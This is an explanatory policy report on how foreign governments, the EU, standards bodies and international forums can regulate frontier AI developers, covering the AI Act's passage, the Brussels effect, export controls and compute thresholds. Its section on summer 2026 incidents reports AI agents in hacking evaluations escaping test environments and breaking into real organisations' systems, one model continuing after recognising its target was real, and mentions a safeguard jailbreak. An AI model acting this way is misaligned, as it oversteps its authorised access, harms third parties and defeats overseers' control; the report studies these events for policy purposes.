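# Reducing AI risk through policy outside the US government: foreign governments, standards bodies and international institutions

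## Who decides on AI policy outside Washington

AI policy is the set of laws, technical standards, government tests and international agreements that shape how companies build and release artificial intelligence. The US federal government gets most of the attention because most of the strongest models come from American companies, but other bodies make AI policy too. The European Union has a binding AI law, the United Kingdom runs a government institute that tests new models, China regulates its own developers, and nearly every country has a seat at the United Nations' talks on AI. The effect of these bodies' decisions on a developer in California ranges from legal obligation to almost nothing.

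Most of the argument concerns *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, answering legal questions and planning a laboratory experiment. In the summer of 2026, frontier models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5, but the group changes every few months.

### Developers in two countries, risks in all of them

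The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The United Kingdom, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of the year's 95 notable models. The figures are only a rough guide, because the research organisation Epoch AI picks the models by hand and counts a model once for each country where an author works. "Notable" is also a broader category than "frontier", because a much-cited model can qualify without being among the strongest.

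The risks of AI are spread much more widely than the companies that develop it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider disruption of society. Malicious use includes cyberattacks, fraud and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability to loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. All of these risks can cross borders. For example, someone in a third country could use an American model to carry out a cyberattack on a hospital in Lisbon.

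Borders matter even less for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters for anyone to download. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. They note that once the parameters are public, the risks spread internationally and irreversibly, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. They conclude, with input from more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, that coalitions usually handle AI risks better than single companies or countries.

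A coalition still has to account for US decisions. In early June 2026, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that defenders wanted for finding holes in their own systems. On 12 June the US government barred all non-US nationals from Mythos 5 and the related Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that serious global governance of AI is a "non-starter" without the United States and its companies, but that other countries can still build regional cooperation even though they cannot predict US policy.

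American states also make AI law. In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. In December, President Trump signed an order meant to curb such state laws. This report does not cover that domestic dispute because its subject is foreign and international policy.

### Levers, and hard and soft law

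A *lever* is a way for a government or other body to change what a developer does. The most familiar is market access, since a company that wants European customers has to accept European conditions. A regulator can also demand information, and a government can refuse an export licence for equipment that chip factories need. Export licences matter because the AI supply chain relies on few companies. According to Stanford HAI, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A country with no frontier developer may therefore still have a lever if one of its companies supplies something that developers or their chipmakers cannot easily replace.

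*Hard law* means rules that a court or regulator can enforce. *Soft law* covers principles, codes and pledges that rest on consent or reputation. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, for example, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries had signed, and they faced no legal consequences. Most of frontier developers' risk management is soft in this sense. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they will manage the risks of more capable models. They note that only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into legal requirements.

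The two are not sharply separate in practice. Companies have more reason to follow a voluntary code when a statute lets them use it to prove compliance, and a statute has less effect if the regulator has no staff to enforce it. For any document, it helps to ask what happens to a company that ignores it and who would impose that consequence.

### The five stages of a policy

Most kinds of policy go through the same five stages, as the EU's AI Act did. The first is the *agenda*, where officials and politicians settle on a problem worth acting on. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set out its thinking on AI in a white paper in February 2020. The second is *drafting*, where a small group writes a text. The Commission published its proposal for the Act in April 2021. The third is *adoption*, the vote or signature that gives the text its force. The European Parliament and the governments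 of the member states adopted the Act in the spring of 2024.

The next stage is *implementation*, in which agencies hire staff, issue guidance and turn general duties into specific ones. For frontier developers, the main product of this stage was the Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary document that a provider (the company that puts a model on the market under its own name) can use to show that it complies with the Act. *Enforcement*, in which a regulator checks conduct and can impose fines, began for these providers in August 2026. The process took six and a half years from white paper to enforcement.

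It is hard to put a problem on the policy agenda deliberately. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data leaves people exposed. Many governments wait, then move quickly after a shock. Outsiders can seldom create that opportunity, but they can have a proposal ready when it comes.

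Policy is easiest to influence while it is being drafted. Suppose a bill requires developers to report "serious incidents". At this stage, a handful of officials decide whether that covers an accident inside a company's own laboratory, before any customer has seen the model. One clear paragraph from somebody who understands how testing works may settle the question, because no minister has yet defended the wording in public and no party has traded a vote for it. Once the law is in force, the same change needs a new proposal and a new majority, and until then lawyers argue about what the phrase means. A US executive order from June 2026 is an example of influence during drafting. It asked companies to submit models voluntarily for safety testing 30 days before release. According to reports cited by Chatham House, the period had been 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

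But drafts are often confidential, so influencing them early is easier mainly for people the drafters already know and trust. Industry can also see that changes are easier to make at this stage, and it usually has more staff to send. Even a good draft leaves some issues to be decided later. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the Parliament and member states added one after ChatGPT had changed the debate.

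The implementation of AI laws gets too little attention. Campaigners, journalists and funders tend to plan around a law's adoption, which is a public event with a date and a vote. Consultations and technical meetings then continue for several years. The companies that must comply keep attending because the details determine their costs, while many of the people who argued for the law have moved on. Yet a duty to "assess and mitigate" a risk means very little until somebody specifies which tests count and how often a company must run them.

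Statistics on AI policy cover its early stages better than its implementation. Stanford HAI maps which countries have published national AI strategies, but cautions that the map shows "policy intent rather than actual progress" and names implementation and regulatory capacity as the next challenge. Capacity is also a question for the richest regulators. As its enforcement powers began, the EU added 38 people to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, and opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The text of the AI Act doesn't show whether the office has enough people to supervise such large companies.

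### The kinds of venue

Six kinds of body make or feed AI policy outside Washington. They differ in what they can produce and in how long they take.

| Kind of venue | Examples | What it produces | Does it bind? | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supranational lawmaker | European Union | Laws that apply in every member state | Yes, with fines | About three years from proposal to law, then one to three more before the duties apply |
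| National government | United Kingdom, Japan, China | Statutes, regulations, export licences | Yes, where the state has jurisdiction | Months for a regulation, one to several years for a statute |
| Standards body | ISO (worldwide), CEN and CENELEC (European) | Technical standards | Only where a law or contract relies on them | About three years |
| Testing institute | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Evaluations of models, sometimes before release | No | Weeks for one model |
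| Intergovernmental forum | G7, OECD, AI summits, UN Global Dialogue | Declarations, principles, shared reports | No | Months for a declaration, about a year for a large report |
| Treaty body | Council of Europe | Treaties | Yes, for states that ratify; companies feel it through national law | Two years or more to negotiate, then ratification |

These times are rough, order-of-magnitude estimates, and individual cases vary widely. Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 asked for the assessment that became the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first edition appeared in January 2025 and second in February 2026. The Singapore Consensus took only about two months, from a meeting in May 2026 to publication in July, but it set out research priorities and required no concessions from governments. The UN General Assembly approved a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue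 on AI Governance in August 2025, and the first dialogue took place in July 2026.

Institutions that act faster mostly have less power over companies. A testing institute can examine a model within weeks but cannot stop its release, while the EU can fine a company for breaking rules that took years to write. If open-weight models stay 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, a dangerous capability that prompts a legislative proposal today will probably be available in a freely downloadable model long before the resulting law applies. This is a reason to prefer laws that set up a procedure, such as a duty to test for whatever is dangerous at the time, over laws that name particular capabilities. Findings from the faster institutions can also inform the slower ones while the rules can still be changed.

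### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 the agenda changed for most of these venues at once. In the middle of the month, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry, disclosed that an AI *agent* (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps on its own) had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability internally, with some of their usual refusals reduced for the purpose, and they had left the test environment to look for the answers. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and published a technical report in late August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, based on that document, that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments.

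The disclosure led Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude models reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. This is Anthropic's account of its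 own mistake, and the company was still arranging an outside review when it published the report.

For policy, the timing of these incidents matters more than their cause. Product law usually applies once a company offers something to customers, but these models were still being tested, and at least two were not on sale and were never meant to be. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. More than three months may have passed before anyone discovered the first intrusion, and the discovery came from a company reading its own logs. Bengio and colleagues had warned in February that models can increasingly tell a test from real use, so a test may miss dangerous behaviour. Here the models instead mistook the real world for a test, and rules about testing have to allow for both problems.

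The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the Anthropic case, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), carries a notice that the content does not represent the official views of the organisation or its members. In Britain, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, reported in October that calls for regulation were growing louder. The European Commission went further and was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October. Both companies had briefed it before disclosing the incidents publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. However, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

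## How a government can bind a developer based abroad

Whether or not the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test, the Commission can pressure OpenAI and Anthropic because both want to sell in Europe. A government has little direct power over a company whose staff, servers and bank accounts are in another country, so it needs to control something the company wants badly enough to change its behaviour.

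### Seven levers

A large economy can usually bind a foreign developer most effectively by setting conditions on access to its market. The EU's AI Act applies to a developer in San Francisco that sells to Europeans, and its fines are based on worldwide turnover (up to 3% for providers of general-purpose models). This approach works when the market is worth more to the developer than compliance costs. A company can defeat it by leaving the market, or by making a separate version for that market and changing nothing elsewhere. Slow enforcement also weakens it. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) gives the example of data protection, where many complaints against American technology companies go to the Irish regulator because their European headquarters are in Ireland. A civil liberties group found in 2021 that 98% of the major cases referred there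 were still unresolved.

A regulator can also demand information. The AI Act lets the AI Office request documents from a model's provider and evaluate the model, using outside experts if it chooses. It can do this before any harm occurs, and most of what it learns about a model used in Europe also applies to the same model in the US. But the regulator has to know what to ask for, and the developer holds the logs. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, says that the Code of Practice asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it, and that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator.

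Testing by agreement avoids some of that reluctance, since the tester cannot fine anybody for what it finds. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that testers, including Britain's AISI, spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before its launch. Such testing gives the developer expert help and the government an early look at the model. However, the developer decides which model to hand over and for how long, and its home government can interfere. Chatham House points out that American limits on foreign access also shut out foreign testing institutes.

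Public procurement lets a government write safety conditions into a contract without passing a law. This works when the government is a big customer with several suppliers to choose from, but works poorly when a ministry wants the single best model and buys little of it. Washington has the advantage here too. RUSI notes that being the US government's trusted partner can help a developer win contracts. Procurement can also weaken safeguards. On 5 June 2026, a US national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

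Local courts can hold a developer liable without a regulator's involvement. If someone used a model to attack a hospital in Lisbon, the hospital might sue the developer in Portugal. Its chances of winning would depend on how much it had to prove about the model's part in the attack. If the developer had no assets within the court's reach, the hospital would also have to persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment. More than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, but Siegmann and Anderljung found that it had not led to significant litigation even in the EU. The EU has since extended the directive to software put on the market from December 2026.

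Control of hardware works only until another supplier catches up or the developer rents chips in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) was meant to close the rental gap in American controls.

The easiest option for a government is to invite companies to a summit and ask for promises. Twenty leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, linked to the Seoul summit of May 2024. Lawmakers can draw on such promises when they write later laws. The promises themselves work when companies don't want to look worse than their rivals, but fail when breaking them has no consequences. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a tracker that gave Anthropic a B– for keeping the Seoul commitments and other leading developers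 a C or worse.

### The Brussels effect

A rule that companies must follow to sell in one market can also change what they do in countries without that rule. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the *Brussels effect*. It is *de facto* when a company voluntarily applies the EU's rule outside the EU, and *de jure* when other lawmakers copy the rule. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had both effects. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study in which 58% of popular websites gave American users the GDPR's rights to erase their data and to take it elsewhere. They also say that six countries, including Japan and Argentina, soon adopted similar rules.

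They wrote when the AI Act was still a draft, and they give five conditions that make a de facto effect more likely:

- The market is large and multinational companies supply it. EU chemicals rules spread abroad because the industry is global, while its metals rules did not because most metal companies sell regionally. The estimates they collected put the EU at 15% to 22% of the world's AI market.
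- The EU's rule is stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respect. Otherwise there is nothing to spread.
- The regulator has the expertise to write workable rules and the capacity to enforce them.
- Demand is *inelastic*, which means that customers inside and outside the EU keep buying even if compliance makes the product somewhat dearer or worse.
- Keeping two versions of the product costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

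The last condition depends on how early in production the two versions have to separate, or "fork". A rule about training data forces an early fork, because the developer may have to train a second model from scratch. A rule that a chatbot must identify itself as a machine allows a late fork, because the developer can comply by adding a line of text for European users. Tesla also forked late when it reduced its Autopilot functions in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

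Siegmann and Anderljung put the decision into an inequality. A company that has already decided to stay in the EU will sell the compliant version everywhere if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

R₁ is the company's revenue outside the EU from the compliant version, and V₁ is the part of the compliance cost that grows with sales there. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for a version that ignores the EU's rule. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with that second version, and D is the cost of maintaining two products. The fixed cost of meeting the EU's rule does not appear, because the company pays it either way.

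Siegmann and Anderljung describe four channels for the de jure effect. Other countries may copy an EU rule because they think it is good, or the EU may promote it in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Companies that already comply may lobby for the same rule elsewhere, so that their local rivals bear the cost too. Finally, the EU can make trade depend on equivalent rules, although Siegmann and Anderljung thought this implausible for AI.

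### Comply, split or withdraw

A hypothetical company has $40 billion in yearly revenue, 20% of it from the EU, and a profit margin of 50%. Complying with a new EU rule costs it $50 million a year, and a separate EU version costs another $200 million.

The company earns 4 billion dollars of profit in the EU, so it will not leave to avoid a compliance cost of 50 million. Complying worldwide costs the same 50 million, while selling a separate version in the EU would cost 250 million in total. The company therefore applies the rule everywhere, though no other country asked it to. A separate version becomes cheaper if applying the rule everywhere would reduce the company's 16 billion dollars of profit outside the EU by more than 200 million, or 1.25%.

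Suppose the rule also delays every launch by some weeks while a regulator reviews the model. Some customers move to faster rivals, and the company loses 3% of its revenue wherever the delay applies.

| Yearly cost to the invented company | Rule without a delay | Rule that delays every launch |
|---|---|---|
| Comply worldwide | $50 million | $650 million |
| Split the product | $250 million | $370 million |
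| Withdraw from the EU | $4 billion | $4 billion |

The delay makes splitting the cheapest choice. Real companies would probably split even sooner, because a delay doesn't require a separate version. They can release the same model in the United States immediately and in Europe when the review ends.

Withdrawal makes sense only if the rule costs the company more than half of its EU revenue, or if it damages business elsewhere in a way that no split can prevent, for example by forcing the company to publish a trade secret. For a small developer, a much lower compliance cost can justify withdrawal. One with 80 million dollars of EU revenue and the same margin would earn 40 million there, less than the 50 million it costs to comply.

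Requirements about training or the security of a model's parameters are expensive to confine to one region, so they have a fair chance of changing practice worldwide. Requirements about release dates will mostly affect when Europeans get the model.

### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Some companies do split their products by region. Apple kept Apple Intelligence off European iPhones until spring 2025, and blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, grants no rights to developers based in the EU. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes a wider pattern of some American companies redesigning only their European services. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected the Digital Markets Act to have little de facto effect, because companies could separate their European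 products cheaply. These cases are weaker evidence of how companies will respond to the AI Act's duties for frontier models, because those duties concern the model more than the features around it. Companies also have an interest in blaming regulators for delays that may have other causes.

For the frontier duties, the best sign of a de facto effect is who signed the Code of Practice. TechTarget's *U.S. could feel effects of EU AI Act as companies comply* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. A company that assesses a model's dangerous capabilities for the AI Office is assessing the same model it sells everywhere. But the Code may not have changed much. CSIS cites a 2025 comparison by Oxford researchers, who found that companies' published safety frameworks already matched many of the Code's measures. If so, the stringency condition is only partly met,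 and the Code's main contribution is to make existing practices harder to drop.

Three American state laws contain measures similar to the Code's, which could suggest a de jure effect. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the law that Illinois adopted in July 2026 all require large developers to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce their models' risks. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the three laws together move American regulation towards something comparable to the AI Act.

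The laws differ considerably in scope, though. The EU's strictest duties begin with models trained using 10²⁵ computing operations. California and New York start at ten times that amount and cover only developers with at least 500 million dollars in yearly revenue. According to Epoch AI estimates used by CSIS, three models exceeded the states' computing threshold in May 2026, and about fifteen more exceeded only the EU's. The state laws also concentrate on catastrophes, such as incidents that kill more than 50 people, while the EU includes violations of fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation. Fine concludes in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* that the California law and the AI Act have little else in common.

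CSIS doubts that US states copied the EU. It points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order set the computing threshold that most state bills still use, and that the order became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. Many of the same people then worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio supported an earlier California bill and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. The same few developers also lobbied everywhere. CSIS calls the result coevolution, which seems to fit the chronology better than the states copying the EU. New York's lawmakers did copy California. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, they amended their law within months to match SB 53.

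There is one fairly clear case of a company asking another government to recognise an EU rule. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked California's governor to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they signed up to the EU's Code or a similar regime. The company argued that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California", as quoted by PYMNTS. Siegmann and Anderljung describe a similar lobbying channel, but they expected companies to seek equal burdens for their local rivals, whereas OpenAI wanted to avoid a second set of obligations.

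Outside the United States, critics see even less copying. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* argues that other governments have borrowed the EU's language about trustworthy AI but not its rules, because of high up-front costs and complexity. It adds that a scandal could still make the Act an attractive template. *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, an academic paper, holds that the Act is too procedural and open-ended for other countries to adopt as a finished product, and that it has influence through regulators learning from one another.

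Siegmann and Anderljung's 2022 forecast therefore holds up in part. They expected a de facto effect for some general-purpose models and thought that California might follow the EU while the federal government would not. They did not foresee how far companies and lawmakers would develop the frontier rules together. The next worldwide standard could come from Illinois, whose law requires an independent audit of a developer's safety practices. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, and auditing a company's safety practices for only one state would be odd.

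### The American counter-lever

The calculation so far assumes that the developer is free to sell abroad. In June 2026 the US government showed that it can withdraw that freedom in an afternoon. A Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States too, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics. It understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could find. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the concern began with researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider.

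*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. It also explains that sorting users by nationality is hard because many people reach a model through software their employer has built on it, and automated systems send requests without anyone logging in. As a result, an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans.

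When the restrictions ended after about 18 days, Fable 5 came back for the general public worldwide, but Mythos 5 went first to American organisations that the US government had approved, while Anthropic discussed access for international partners. The EU could not take up Anthropic's earlier offer until the US government made a decision.

This weakens the threat of exclusion from a foreign market, because the EU cannot usefully threaten to keep out a model that Washington may withhold anyway. If European banks and hospitals come to rely on such models to find security flaws in their systems, regulators may also worry that strict demands will lead to a loss of access. The stated reason for the June order was national security, and nothing suggests that it was a reply to foreign regulation. But foreign governments now know that Washington has this power and how quickly it takes effect.

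The threat of trade retaliation adds to the problem. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory towards American technology companies. Tariffs can hurt carmakers and farmers who have nothing to do with AI, so trade ministers and heads of government take over decisions about a model. The effect is hard to measure from outside, because a regulator under such pressure may open fewer cases or take longer over them.

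Cutting off foreign access to American models also hurts the United States. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, warned against restricting access to the best American models, and that one venture capitalist called the controls "hugely bearish" for investors. Each new cut-off also gives foreign customers another reason to find a supplier that Washington does not control. RUSI expects restrictions to push other countries towards Chinese open-weight models, and Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

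### Joint action and domestic capacity

Several governments can adopt the same rule together. If the EU's partners joined it and raised the share of the invented company's revenue covered by the rule from 20% to 35%, leaving those markets would cost the company 7 billion dollars of profit instead of 4 billion. The US government would also have to retaliate against more countries at once. A coalition does less to stop the company from making a separate version for the markets under the rule. With the rule that delays every launch, the coalition would have to cover two-thirds of the company's revenue before a separate version was no longer worth its cost, and that share is hard to reach without the United States. Joint action is therefore more promising for demands that a company would meet once for everybody, such as an evaluation or an incident report.

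Governments can also bargain over access. The G7 summit in June 2026 included attempts to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for advanced models. RUSI found the outcome inconclusive and proposes shared standards for who gets access and on what terms, so that developers would not each have to deal with the US government alone. Contracts offer some protection too. After the American tariffs of April 2025, Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. However, a lawsuit takes time, and Anthropic complied with the June order immediately even though it disagreed.

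The slowest response is to build domestic capacity. The European Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand computing infrastructure, and a group of British companies that includes BAE Systems has announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model. RUSI doubts that such plans will bring real independence. A model developed at home may still run on imported chips, for example. The US rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

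But a country may not need full independence to bargain. If it can fall back on a model some months behind the frontier, it loses less when it is cut off from the best one, so it has less reason to soften its rules to keep access. The easiest fallback is an open-weight model it has already downloaded, although such models carry risks.

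## How the EU makes and amends its AI law

Three institutions negotiate the rules that foreign developers must follow in Europe. The European Commission proposes a law. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 member states meet, must then agree on the same text. The EU used this process, called the *ordinary legislative procedure*, to pass the AI Act in 2024 and to amend it in 2026.

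### From the Commission's draft to the Official Journal

A different person controls the wording at each step, and an outsider who arrives late finds the text closed.

| Step | Who holds the pen | What an outsider can submit | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Officials in the Commission department responsible | Answers to the public consultation, cost data, definitions | When the Commission adopts the proposal |
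| Parliament | The rapporteur, a member appointed by the committee | Ready-made amendments, sent to a member's office | After the committee's deadline for amendments |
| Council | The government holding the rotating presidency | Suggested wording, sent to a national ministry | When the governments settle their negotiating position |
| Trilogue | Negotiators from Parliament and Council, with the Commission's help | Informal comments on disputed lines | When the negotiators reach a deal |
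| Final votes and publication | Lawyers who check the text in every official language | Corrections of errors | For matters of substance, from the start |

Only the Commission can propose a law like the AI Act. A figure for the cost of a test helps its officials more than a statement of support, because they can use the figure in the draft. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI by its use, so software that sorts job applicants would have faced strict duties and a spam filter hardly any. As the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) explains, the main responsibility lay with the provider of the finished system. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which can sort applicants, filter spam and write malware.

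In Parliament, the rapporteur drafts the position and negotiates it with "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups. Any member can propose amendments in committee, so an outsider can suggest one by sending a member's assistant the Commission's wording, a replacement and a sentence of justification. Parliament's position of June 2023, which followed the release of ChatGPT, put duties on every provider of a *foundation model*, the usual term at the time for a general-purpose model.

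In the Council, a working party of national officials reviews the proposal line by line. These officials follow instructions from their governments, so campaigners usually achieve more by persuading the ministry at home than by travelling to Brussels. The Council's position of December 2022 already mentioned general-purpose AI but left most of the detail for the Commission to settle later.

Parliament and the Council then reconcile their positions in a *trilogue*, a series of closed meetings with the Commission. The negotiators work from a table with columns for the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position, the Council's position and the draft agreement. The table for the 2026 amendments, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is 228 pages long. The public cannot attend the meetings or formally comment, but lobbyists do obtain such documents,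 and a Bavarian business association put this one on its website.

Once the negotiators have a deal, Parliament and the Council almost always approve it unchanged. For example, Parliament adopted the negotiated text of the 2026 amendments on 16 June without further changes, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2026). An approved law becomes official when the EU publishes it in the Official Journal, its legal gazette.

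### Three governments against binding rules

In autumn 2023 Spain, which held the Council presidency, proposed stricter duties for more powerful models. Negotiators had made progress on this tiered approach when Germany, France and Italy objected in November. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed their objection to pressure from domestic AI companies. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were developing foundation models.

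France, Germany and Italy asked for "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that a code would bind the companies that chose to sign it, but there would be no sanctions at first. Signatories would publish data sheets on their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*, the governments wanted the law to cover general-purpose systems and their uses rather than the underlying models.

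Leaving foundation models out of the law would have kept it closer to the Commission's original design and spared European start-ups some costs. But a small company that built a product on someone else's model would have been responsible for defects that only the model's developer could find and fix. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that the exclusion would be remembered as a historic failure.

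The three governments' power to stop the law depended on the Council's voting rule. Adoption needs a *qualified majority*: 55% of the member states, which means 15 of 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. To block a law on population grounds, at least four states with more than 35% of the population have to withhold their support. The population shares for 2026 are in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025):

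Germany 18.47% + France 15.18% + Italy 13.19% = 46.84%

The other 24 states have 53.16% of the population, below the 65% threshold, but the law would still pass because three states are too few to block it. If Malta, with 0.13% of the population, joined the three, they could block it. The same was true in 2023, when the three had 47.07%.

Small states matter in other combinations too. Germany and France together have 33.65% of the EU's population, so they could block a law with Bulgaria and Malta instead of Italy. Any 13 states can also block a law, because it needs the support of 15, and the 13 smallest have less than 10% of the population. In November 2023, an undecided small government may therefore have been a better target for a campaigner than the German or French government. But the Council prefers not to outvote its largest members, so Germany, France and Italy had influence even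 without a fourth state.

The Commission responded with a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to Taylor Wessing. In December 2023, the negotiators reached a deal that requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with *systemic risk*, the large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

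These duties are binding and carry fines, so the three governments did not get self-regulation. The duties are also narrower than those Parliament wanted for every foundation model, and providers can rely on the voluntary Code of Practice. The November paper is probably only part of the reason the duties were reduced, since Spain had already proposed concentrating on the most powerful models.

### The computing threshold

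The negotiators chose the amount of computing used in training as the test for systemic risk because a company could apply it before anyone had seen its model cause harm. Under *Article 51*, published in the European Commission's official online text, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers). The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models.

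A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the numerical values that the developer adjusts in training, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs

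6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just over the threshold. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) puts it at roughly 4 × 10²⁵.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, also discusses estimates based on hardware. If a company runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages 40% of that in practice, the total is about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. A regulator can compare this with the estimate from the simple formula and ask about any large gap. Some gaps are innocent, because the formula overstates the computing for the many models that use only part of their parameters for each token.

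A provider above the threshold can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not create systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold.

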